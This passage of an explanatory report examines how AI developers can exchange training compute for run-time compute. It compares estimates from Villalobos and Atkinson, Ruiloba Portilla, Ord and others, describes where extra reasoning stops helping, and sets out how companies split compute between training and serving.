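The survey gives two different figures for overtraining. In its table, a developer uses 1.2 OOMs more training compute to save 0.7 OOM at run time. In its summary's example, matching DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 1 OOM less run-time compute takes 2 OOMs more training compute. The average rates are similar, at 1.7 and 2 OOMs of training compute per OOM saved, but the two figures don't fit on one curve. If the marginal rate has already reached 6 to 1 after a saving of 0.7 OOM, saving the remaining 0.3 OOM takes at least 1.8 OOMs more training compute, which brings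 the total to at least 3 OOMs instead of the example's 2.

The loss formula from the Chinchilla study helps to settle this. It is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can beat. Shrinking the model raises the A term, so the developer has to lower the B term by adding data. With the study's exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a developer who starts from the model that minimises training compute reaches the 6-to-1 price after saving about 0.8 OOM at run time, for 1.2 OOMs of training. That is close to the table. Saving a full OOM would take almost 5 OOMs of training, because the A term would use up nearly all the loss the developer can allow. So 1.2 and 0.7 are the right figures for how far overtraining can go, and 2 to 1 is at best a rough average price.

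By the same formula, if the developer stops at an exchange rate of 2 to 1, the span shrinks to 0.6 OOM saved at run time for 0.4 OOM of training compute. With a different cut-off, the survey would have found quite different spans in the same data.

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to a network's output. One order of magnitude (OOM) of extra training compute reduces run-time compute by about one OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson found that pruning works slightly better at larger scales. For each OOM increase in training compute, the range over which run-time compute can be traded grows by 0.08 OOM, and the run-time saving per OOM of extra training rises by 0.5.

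Tree search allows training compute and run-time compute to be exchanged over a span of 1.6 orders of magnitude in each direction. The span falls suddenly towards zero as a program approaches perfect performance, which makes it hard to apply a rate from weak programs to strong ones.

For resampling, the survey's example is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests that generated many programs and filtered them. A version with 1 OOM less training compute could have matched it with about 1.5 OOMs more run-time compute. The exchange extends much further when a developer can check answers easily and failed attempts do no harm, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass automatic tests. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could usefully apply 6 OOMs (a million times) more run-time compute to each problem and cut training compute by 3 OOMs, to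 a thousandth. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, and mentioned hacking and chip design as possibilities. An increase of 6 OOMs is also well beyond what most researchers have tried; the 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*, for example, are an increase of 4 OOMs.

The survey has no figure for chain of thought, because in 2023 people could ask a model to reason step by step but had no setting to vary how much it reasoned. Developers have since expanded this technique more than the other four.

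### Using several techniques at once

Villalobos and Atkinson found that, in at least some cases, the savings from two techniques add up, so two techniques that each save 1 OOM save 2 OOMs together. They considered this a special case. Overtraining and pruning both work by reducing the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one has less to gain from the other. Overtraining and tree search work in different ways and combine well. Since a third technique usually adds little, Villalobos and Atkinson put the total at around 2 to 3 OOMs, or 6 or more when answers are easy to check. Two OOMs is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

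A developer can use the full 2 to 3 OOMs only if the model starts at one end of the combined curve, and few models do. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were not pruned or overtrained, so their developers could still have reduced run-time compute. They also used no search or chain of thought, so their users could still have added run-time compute to get better results. A model that already reasons at length has less room to improve by adding more.

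As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save around 1 OOM of either kind of compute in exchange for "somewhat more than 1 OOM" of the other. Epoch AI later dropped the "somewhat more than" for simplicity, and its *Train Once Deploy Many* puts the rate at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty".

The rounding has little effect on Epoch AI's calculation of how a company should divide its total compute between training a model and serving it. The division that minimizes total compute is half and half at a rate of 1, and two-thirds for training and one-third for serving at a rate of 2. For a forecast of what a smaller developer could do, the difference between the two rates matters a great deal. Using 3 OOMs less training compute requires 1,000 times as much run-time compute per task at a rate of 1, and a million times as much at a rate of 2.

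### An estimate from recent benchmark scores

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in a programme run by MIRI, looked for the exchange between training and run-time compute in public test results, including those of reasoning models. The data combined benchmark scores and output token counts published by the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results into training-compute bands, each half an order of magnitude wide, and eight output-token bands, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination.

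On a chart of training compute against tokens, combinations with similar scores formed rough L-shapes, the expected pattern if each kind of compute can replace the other only near the corner. In a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. This comparison counts only the tokens a model writes, but with long documents a model may use more compute to read the question than to answer it.

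The best-known figure from the analysis concerns GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models in the band at 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models in the band at 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, and the logarithm of 14.4 is 1.16. A difference of 1.4 OOMs would be a factor of 25. (Someone may have read "14 times" as "1.4 OOMs", though this is only a guess.)

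Even the 1.16 figure is imprecise, because two models from half-OOM bands that start one OOM apart can differ in training compute by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. Depending on where the best models fell within their bands, the rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 OOMs of tokens per OOM of training compute.

The rate in FLOP also depends on how much smaller the model trained with less compute is. Under the square-root rule, ten times more training compute gives a model 3.2 times larger, so each token from the smaller model takes 0.5 OOM less compute. That reduces the rate from 1.16 to 0.66.

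| How much larger the model with 10 times more training compute is | Run-time OOMs per training OOM, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Same size, trained on 10 times more data | 1.16 |
| 1.4 times larger | 1.0 |
| 3.2 times larger (square-root rule) | 0.66 |
| 10 times larger, trained on the same data | 0.16 |

The second row is there because recent models often don't follow the square-root rule. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute, but they use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token, a ratio of only 1.4. The true value for GPQA probably lies between the second and third rows, unless the models in the lower band were also newer. Ruiloba Portilla found that model size, relative to the size that minimises training compute, falls by 42% each year. If the models in the lower band were a year newer on average, the square-root estimate would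 fall from 0.66 to about 0.4.

Attention makes much less difference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* accounts for it by adding 2 × layers × attention width × context length to the 2N FLOP for each token. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B (32 layers and a width of 4,096), this addition is about 13% of the 2N FLOP by the end of an 8,000-token answer.

A larger problem is that the comparison may be between different kinds of model. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If the token counts are totals for one pass through the set, the models with more training compute generated about 560 tokens per question, which is typical of an ordinary model, and those with less generated about 8,100, which is typical of a reasoning model. The models with less training compute would then have benefited from a training method whose effect isn't included in either compute figure. The rate would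 understate how many more tokens an ordinary model with as little training compute would need to reach 70%, if it could reach 70% at all.

### Two models from the same release

Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids much of this difficulty, because OpenAI released both on the same day and users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. Both usually improved with more tokens. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

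Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model benefits most on tasks already within its reach, and that the larger one uses extra tokens better on harder tasks. Snell and colleagues likewise found that extra run-time compute hardly helped a small model on the hardest questions. But Ruiloba Portilla also writes, when discussing policy, that run-time compute replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks". This does not fit with the earlier suggestion, because if the larger model gains more from each token on hard tasks, the smaller one falls further behind there as both use more tokens.

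Each model's slope comes from only two points, at low and high effort, so a ratio such as 5.15 could be large mainly because the smaller model's line was nearly flat. These ratios compare the two models' gains from tokens, whereas an exchange rate would divide the gain from an OOM of training compute by the gain from an OOM of run-time compute. Ruiloba Portilla calculated both of those gains but published only the ratios between models. Someone with the underlying scores could calculate an exchange rate for each benchmark, which would be better evidence than the GPQA figure.

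### Stopping the training of one model early

Another way to hold the method fixed is to use a single model at different stages of its training. Its size never changes, so every token takes about the same compute and no conversion is needed. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and measured the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved.

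With eight attempts per problem, an early version of the model had slightly higher coverage than the finished version's score with one attempt, and it had used 92% less training compute. Eight attempts are 0.9 OOMs of run-time compute and a 92% reduction is 1.1 OOMs of training compute, so the rate is 0.8 OOMs of run-time compute per OOM of training compute. Amer and colleagues also had to run the model many times during training to find where to stop. Including that compute lowers the reduction to 85.5% and raises the rate to about 1.1.

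The result probably overstates the value of run-time compute. TinyLlama was trained on about 1,800 tokens per parameter, and late in such a long run each further token adds little, so a developer loses little by stopping early. The score for eight attempts is also coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct and so assumes a perfect verifier.

The Pythia models, which trained on far less data, have worse rates where a rate can be calculated. Stopping Pythia-1B at 80,000 training steps instead of 143,000 saves 0.25 OOM of training compute. The finished model solved 3.0% of HumanEval. The earlier version solved 2.8% with four attempts and 3.8% with eight, so it needed between 0.6 and 0.9 OOM of extra run-time compute to catch up. That is 2.4 to 3.6 OOM of run-time compute for each OOM of training compute saved. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the finished model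 solved only five. Pythia-2.8B scored lower at the end of training than at 80,000 steps, so no rate can be calculated for it. Differences this small are mostly noise, so the TinyLlama figure deserves more weight.

Heavy use soon cancels TinyLlama's saving. Making eight attempts adds seven answers' worth of compute per question, and a training token costs three times as much as a run-time token, so the extra attempts use up the saving once single answers would have come to about 0.8 trillion tokens. (The break-even formula in *FLOP-Efficient Training* allows twice as many, because it assumes that a training token costs six times as much.)

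### Ord's rule of thumb

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple rule in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of run-time compute

One OOM of run-time compute is therefore worth 0.7 OOM of pretraining, or a factor of about five. The exchange rate, as defined here, is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 OOM of run-time compute per OOM of pretraining. A model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would perform like one with 10^26.8 FLOP of pretraining, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

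The figure 0.7 comes from earlier work. Ord drew on Jones's Hex paper and Villalobos and Atkinson's survey for his estimate that an order of magnitude (OOM) of run-time compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 OOM of pretraining compute, and 0.7 is about the middle of that range. His October revision of the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), gives the same range as a factor of 3 to 10, but bases it only on the survey.

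Taken literally, the rule applies at the same exchange rate without limit. It would credit a 10^24 FLOP model with the performance of a 10^31 FLOP model if someone used 10 OOMs more compute at run time. Ord warns in both versions that performance often plateaus, and specifies in the later one that this happens after "a few orders of magnitude". The rule also needs a baseline for the usual amount of run-time compute, which has risen greatly since reasoning models appeared.

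Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking roughly tests the rule. Extended thinking used 1 to 1.3 OOMs more tokens, which under the rule should help as much as 5 to 8 times more pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate works out at about 3.2 times. For this model, at least, 0.7 OOMs of pretraining per OOM of tokens is too high, and 0.4 to 0.5 would be closer.

### How far do the estimates agree?

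The table collects the rates in one form, as run-time OOMs per training OOM. A higher rate makes training compute harder to replace.

| Estimate | Domain | Unit of run-time compute | Rate | Span, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, overtraining | Language-model loss | FLOP per token | 0.6 | 1.2 training, 0.7 run-time |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, pruning | Trained networks | FLOP per forward pass | About 1 | About 1 of each |
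| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search | Game programs | FLOP per move | 1 | 1.6 of each |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, resampling | Programming contests | FLOP per problem | 1.45 | 1 training, 1.45 run-time |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checking | Proofs, programs with tests | FLOP per problem | 2 | 3 training, 6 run-time |
| Jones | Hex, 9×9 board | FLOP per move | 1.2 | 2.3 training, 2.7 run-time |
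| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Maths and science questions | Tokens | 2 to 2.6 | 0.5 training, 1 to 1.3 run-time |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | Science questions | Tokens | 1.4 | 1 training |
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected | Science questions | Tokens | 1.16 | 1 training |
| Ruiloba Portilla, converted | Science questions | FLOP, by the square-root rule | 0.66 | 1 training |
| Amer and colleagues, TinyLlama | Programming, perfect verifier | FLOP per problem | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 training, 0.9 run-time |
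| Forethought (Ord's rule) | Language models in general | Not specified | 1.4 (range 1 to 2) | A few, run-time |

Most of the dozen rates are between 0.6 and 2, but many have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each came from new data. Ord's rule rests on Epoch AI's survey and on Jones, and Epoch AI's later value of about 1 is its interpretation of the same survey. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), an analysis of diminishing returns to compute, also cites Villalobos and Atkinson for its assumption that doubling training compute and halving run-time compute leaves performance unchanged.

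Ruiloba Portilla's data are new, and the analysis presents 1.4 as in line with the survey. That figure also almost exactly matches what Ord's rule implies, but only because of an arithmetic mistake. The corrected figure of 1.16 is still compatible with the survey, as is nearly any value between 1 and 2. If the square-root rule holds, the estimate in FLOP, which is what the survey measured, falls outside that range.

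The shape of the curves also helps explain why the rates come out near 1. The slope of an L-shaped curve passes through 1 somewhere around its corner. Villalobos and Atkinson kept only the part of each curve where the exchange rate was better than 6 to 1, which excludes any average rate above 6 or below one-sixth. A researcher who averages only over the region where exchange works well is likely to find a rate between about one-half and 2, whatever the technique.

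Selecting the best models adds another distortion, because a group of 60 results will usually have a better top ten than a group of 15, even if the models in both are equally good on average. The ten best results in a group also tend to come from the newest models with the best training methods. Each point on Ruiloba Portilla's line through the token bands averages a different set of models, so the line does not show how any one model's performance changes as it uses more tokens. Some of what appears to be an effect of tokens is therefore an effect of release date. Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models, and a factor-of-two error in either band would change the denominator by 0.3 OOM.

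Comparisons that hold most other things constant give less uniform results. Jones used one training method throughout and found a rate of 1.2 OOMs of run-time compute per OOM of training compute. For TinyLlama with a perfect verifier, the rate was about 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested on questions without a verifier, needed 2 to 2.6 OOMs of tokens per OOM of training. The rate probably depends on how easily someone can recognise a right answer, but the evidence is weak, with only one model in each case.

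Differences in the exchange rate matter a great deal when the saving in training compute is large. To save 2 OOMs of training compute, a developer would need about 20 times more run-time compute per task at a rate of 0.66, and about 160,000 times more at 2.6. For a saving of one OOM, a rate of 1 to 1.5 is a reasonable guess on tasks with dependable checks, and 2 or more is safer on tasks without them. There is very little evidence for savings beyond one OOM. Apart from combinations of techniques, the only estimates in the table that cover a saving of 2 OOMs or more in training compute are Jones's for a board game and the survey's for answers that are easy to check.

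## Where does extra run-time compute stop helping?

A developer who tries to replace several OOMs of training compute with run-time compute will usually reach a point where adding more stops raising performance. One cause is an unreliable verifier, as the results on repeated sampling showed. Performance also levels off for reasons that a better verifier wouldn't fix, and some of these are much easier to overcome than others.

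### Facts and skills the model never learned

Suppose a user asks when a village school opened, and the date is in neither the model's training data nor the prompt. The model might infer from the style of the building that the school opened within a certain 50-year period, but further reasoning can't narrow this down. If the model picks years from that period at random, 50 attempts will include the right year about 64% of the time. More attempts raise this chance, but someone who doesn't already know the date can't tell which attempt is right.

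A long enough search can in principle solve a maths problem, because the answer follows from things the model already knows. Most professional work requires both factual knowledge and reasoning. For example, a lawyer has to know what a statute says and how to apply it.

Missing facts firmly limit only a model that can't look them up. A model like Llama 3 8B needs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, including attention, to read a 100,000-token legal code, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. Missing skills are harder to supply at run time. A programming manual helps only a model that can already follow it. The small Pythia models, which solved no contest problems in 10,000 tries, would probably have gained little from one.

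Some plateaus only look like missing knowledge. On HealthBench, the set of medical-advice questions, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model levelled off within its usual token budget. Yet the best of ten shorter attempts scored far higher than one long attempt in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, so the models could often write a better answer but couldn't tell that it was better. (Another language model did the grading, so part of the difference is probably luck in the scores.)

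### The same mistake in every attempt

Extra attempts help only if they fail in different ways. If 15 models each answer 75% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right 98% of the time. But real models' mistakes overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

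For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because on a test with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Forecasts show how much correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between two people. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

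error variance of the average forecast = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ² is the error variance of one forecaster. As n grows, the second term disappears and the first remains. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 8%, and no number of forecasts can reduce it by more than 12%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reductions are 32% and 55%.

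The comparison with people is rough because the figures for people come from earlier research. Some correlation between errors is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong.

Combining answers from different models may help even less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

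### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can also reduce accuracy, which researchers call inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to provoke it. In some experiments, they gave the model a reasoning budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In others, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those reached with shorter reasoning to those reached with longer reasoning.

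The answer to the counting questions is always two. In a typical one, the user has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asks how many fruits there are.

| Task | What happened as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant maths | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was fairly stable |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with set budgets; o3 improved |
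| Predicting grades from data with misleading features | Several models relied more on the misleading features |
| Zebra puzzles, which require combining many clues | Accuracy fell when models chose their own length; with set budgets, several improved and others showed no clear trend |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped the most. When a counting question contained five irrelevant maths statements, R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. In their written reasoning, models often started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details and got the question wrong.

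Comparing short and long answers doesn't establish that length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may then write more. The zebra puzzles suggest that this happens, since accuracy didn't clearly fall there when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks is better evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy, because it appeared both when the researchers compared short and long answers and when they set the budget.

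Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on standard arithmetic tests, and giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed the grade predictions. A forecaster probably doesn't need to allow for a large effect on ordinary work. Still, real prompts often contain irrelevant material, and more recent models still have the problem to some extent. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi-K3 at four levels of reasoning effort on four benchmarks, and higher effort did not always raise the success rate.

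*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort, even when they solved more tasks in total, as in one comparison with a net gain of 16 tasks. Chance accounts for some of these failures. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task at either setting, one run at each will show a success at lower effort and a failure at higher effort 16% of the time. A user who gets only one run is still left with a failed task, whether or not chance caused it.

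More reasoning within a single call to the model can stop helping while a larger total budget still helps. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. McFadyen and colleagues kept each call to that limit and still raised the average score by about 12 points by letting the model make many more calls and submit more answers.

### Mistakes in seeing

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

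A likely reason is that the model converts the picture into an internal representation before it reasons. If the representation leaves out the steam above one mug, thinking longer won't restore it. A model that can crop and enlarge the picture can look again, but Kelly and colleagues deliberately tested models without such tools.

More reasoning can lower a model's score on questions about images. In *CaveBench* (2026), which asks six-step questions about pictures of physics experiments, higher effort lowered Gemini's score from 15.5% to 8.0%, though it raised that of another model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0%. The paper suggests that at higher effort a model may attend to more details of an image but misinterpret them, and then carry the mistakes into its answer.

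Repeated attempts may help where longer reasoning does not. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 100% when allowed four tries, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly every time. Many of their failures were therefore on questions they could sometimes answer correctly. Other errors persist across attempts. In an example from the AI company Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were asked three times whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps, and they wrongly answered no every time. Elorian chose this example to show a failure, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are.

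### Time

At 100 tokens per second, a model takes five minutes to write a 30,000-token answer. A single chain of thought 1,000 times as long takes about three and a half days, and one a million times as long takes nine and a half years. A developer could therefore use the six orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute in Villalobos and Atkinson's most favourable case only by running most of the work in parallel.

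With enough hardware, a thousand separate 30,000-token answers still take five minutes. Extra hardware doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. Many tasks are a mixture, and a formula called Amdahl's law gives the time they take. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence and n processors divide the rest equally, then

time = time on one processor × (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a tenth of the 30-million-token task has to run in sequence, 100 processors reduce the time from 83 hours to about 9, and adding more cannot reduce it below 8.3 hours. Real teams of agents do somewhat worse, because they also have to share results.

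This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that parallel attempts helped most when a model simply writes an answer and least when each action depends on earlier ones, as in software repair.

Very long chains also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. In the same tests, a program summarized long runs whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. At that rate, a chain of 30 million tokens would need more than 200 summaries, any of which might omit a detail that matters later.

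Whether three and a half days is too long depends on the threshold. It would be fast for a job that takes a person a month, but too slow to stop a cyberattack in progress. The token totals for agents make the wait look longer than it is, because they include text the model reads, which takes much less time than writing.

### Beyond the range of training

Reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to use chains of thought up to a certain length. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman distinguished two things that might happen when the model gets a larger budget than that. If the longest chains in training were 100,000 tokens, the model might stop improving beyond that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. The same distinction applies to other methods a model learns in training,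 such as working in a team of agents.

A single unusually long training task shouldn't set the limit, since the model will have learned little from it. Tillman therefore defines the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use at most N FLOP. A model extrapolates if it keeps improving, by the same method, when it uses more than N FLOP on a task.

The percentile weights tasks by the compute they use. Suppose a training run has 990 tasks that use one unit of compute each and ten that use 1,000 units each. The ten long tasks are 1% of the tasks but take 91% of the compute, so N is 1,000 units. In Tillman's example, one task uses 10^21 FLOP and all the others use 10^17. The long task determines N unless there are at least 990,000 others, because with fewer it takes more than 1% of the total compute.

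Tillman proposes two measures of extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those the earlier trend would predict:

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

C is the compute per task, and f is a curve fitted to the results below N. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in C and reaches 60% at N. The trend predicts 80% at 100N. If the model scores 70% there, its slope is 0.5.

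Tillman expects high ceilings where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in maths and hacking, and thinks that in many cases there may be no absolute ceiling. But MIRI found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period it examined, which gives some reason for doubt.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 probably didn't extrapolate, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before the essay, perhaps only in some domains. Other results fit this history. *s1* (2025), an early study of how to control the length of reasoning, found that performance eventually leveled off with the methods it examined, or that the methods failed because researchers couldn't control the length or the context window was too small.

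Newer models make much better use of large budgets. AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, progress was about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the larger budget. AISI also cites an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and got further than earlier models.

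None of these results shows that models extrapolate beyond N, because the developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks. That would have raised N, so a model could use 50 million tokens well without exceeding it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because laboratories don't publish how much compute they use on each training task. Most also hide their models' full reasoning. Kimi-K3 was the only model in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* whose full reasoning was visible.

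A plateau is also hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may come from a time limit, a cap on the number of actions or poor handling of long texts, any of which an evaluator could change while using the same model. A laboratory could settle the question for one of its models by publishing N and the model's performance below and above N.

### What the limits do to the curve

Extra run-time compute stops helping when a model has had too little training to learn a skill the task requires. The model then fails at any run-time budget, so the iso-capability curve becomes vertical. The same happens when a model working alone lacks facts or misreads images, but tools for searching documents or enlarging images can move the vertical part of the curve to the left, reducing the training compute needed. The curve also becomes vertical when a system chooses its answer by vote and the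 candidate answers share the same mistakes. A better verifier can let extra run-time compute keep helping for longer, as long as the model is occasionally right.

Inverse scaling, where extra reasoning harms performance, would bend the curve backwards, because above some run-time budget a model would need more training to compensate. A developer who knows the best budget can stop there, which makes the curve vertical from that point up. Finding the best budget takes some testing because it differs between models and tasks.

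A deadline rules out the largest run-time budgets. The training requirement is then the training compute needed at the highest run-time budget that still meets the deadline. Faster chips and better ways of dividing up work raise that budget and so lower the requirement. Smaller models also tend to generate tokens faster, so they can use more of them before the deadline.

Without extrapolation, the curve becomes vertical at the largest amount of compute per task that the model learned to use, and extending that range takes more training. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million attempts at tasks, each using 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 10^23 FLOP. Training it on a million attempts of 10^19 FLOP each would take 10^25 FLOP. If the model extrapolates with a ceiling of 100, it can keep improving up to 10^19 FLOP per task with only the original 10^23 FLOP of training. With a slope below 1,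 however, it will gain less from the extra compute than the earlier trend predicts.

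## Why do developers spend extra training compute to make models cheaper to run?

Developers can also use more training compute so that each task takes less run-time compute. This saves compute overall when people use the model heavily, because the developer trains it once but runs it on every task.

### The cheapest point on the curve

Let T be the training compute, i the run-time compute per task, n the number of tasks the model will do in its lifetime, and r the exchange rate. The developer wants the smallest total, T + n × i, that still reaches the capability threshold. If r is constant across the span, every pair of T and i on the iso-capability curve satisfies

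log T + (log i) / r = constant

Suppose the developer raises T by 1%. Performance stays the same if i falls by r%. The extra training takes 0.01 × T, and the run-time saving is 0.01 × r × n × i. More training is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than the cost. At the best point they are equal, so

n × i = T / r

Total run-time compute should therefore equal training compute divided by r. With r = 1.4, the value implied by Ord's rule of thumb, the best split is 58% of total compute for training and 42% for running the model.

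Along the curve, i is proportional to T^−r. Substituting this into the equation above shows that the best T grows as n^(1/(1 + r)). With r = 1.4, if the developer expects a million times as many tasks, the best T rises by 6 / 2.4 = 2.5 OOMs and run-time compute per task falls by 3.5 OOMs. The table gives an invented example.

| | 7.1 million tasks | 7.1 trillion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
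| Run-time FLOP per task | 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Run-time FLOP for all tasks | 7.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Total FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Doing all 7.1 trillion tasks with the smaller model would take about 1,300 times as much compute as training the larger model and using that instead. With the larger model, a developer can do a million times as many tasks with only about 320 times as much compute. Epoch AI describes this as increasing returns to scale. At an exchange rate of 1, doubling both training compute and total run-time compute quadruples a model's output. The returns can't increase forever, because producing a useful token takes at least about one FLOP.

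In practice the exchange would stop much sooner. A model trained with 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 20 tokens per parameter uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the run-time budget in the right-hand column would cover about ten tokens per task, too few for most work. Overtraining would allow more tokens, but 2.5 OOMs of training is close to the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought several techniques could achieve together.

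If the span covers only one order of magnitude of training compute, the developer should go to the end of it, using 10^25 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^15 FLOP per task. Running the model would then take almost 3,000 times as much compute as training it, so the T / r rule would no longer hold.

The rule depends on r, but not very sensitively:

| Exchange rate r | Training share of total compute | Rise in best T for a million times more tasks, in OOMs |
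|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 58% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 2.6 | 72% | 1.7 |

Developers also have to guess n before they train. With r = 1.4, a developer whose model gets ten times the expected use spends about 80% more compute than the best choice would have required. If the model gets a tenth of the expected use, the excess is about 60%. Both excesses are large, but much smaller than the tenfold error in the forecast.

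### Do companies divide their spending this way?

Ege Erdil used this reasoning in a post for Epoch AI to explain why a year of serving customers took OpenAI about as much compute as training a model, although there is no obvious reason why the two should be close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is about 36 trillion a year. Leading models were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

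Erdil argues that developers do this because a large imbalance between training and running wastes compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running its model could use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for running. Its total would fall from 101 units to 20, with no change in quality. The best amounts for training and running would differ by more than a factor of ten only if the exchange rate were below 0.1 or above 10, and no measured average rate is that extreme.

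The argument requires only that the laboratory can trade training compute for run-time compute near its current position. Erdil thought it would most likely fail if developers had already used every way of saving run-time compute and still faced more demand, in which case they would spend most of their compute on running models. Erdil also left out the falling price of compute, which makes run-time compute later cheaper than training compute today, and limits on memory speed, which may affect running a model more than training it.

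Public figures on company spending are consistent with rough parity:

- OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on run-time compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI.
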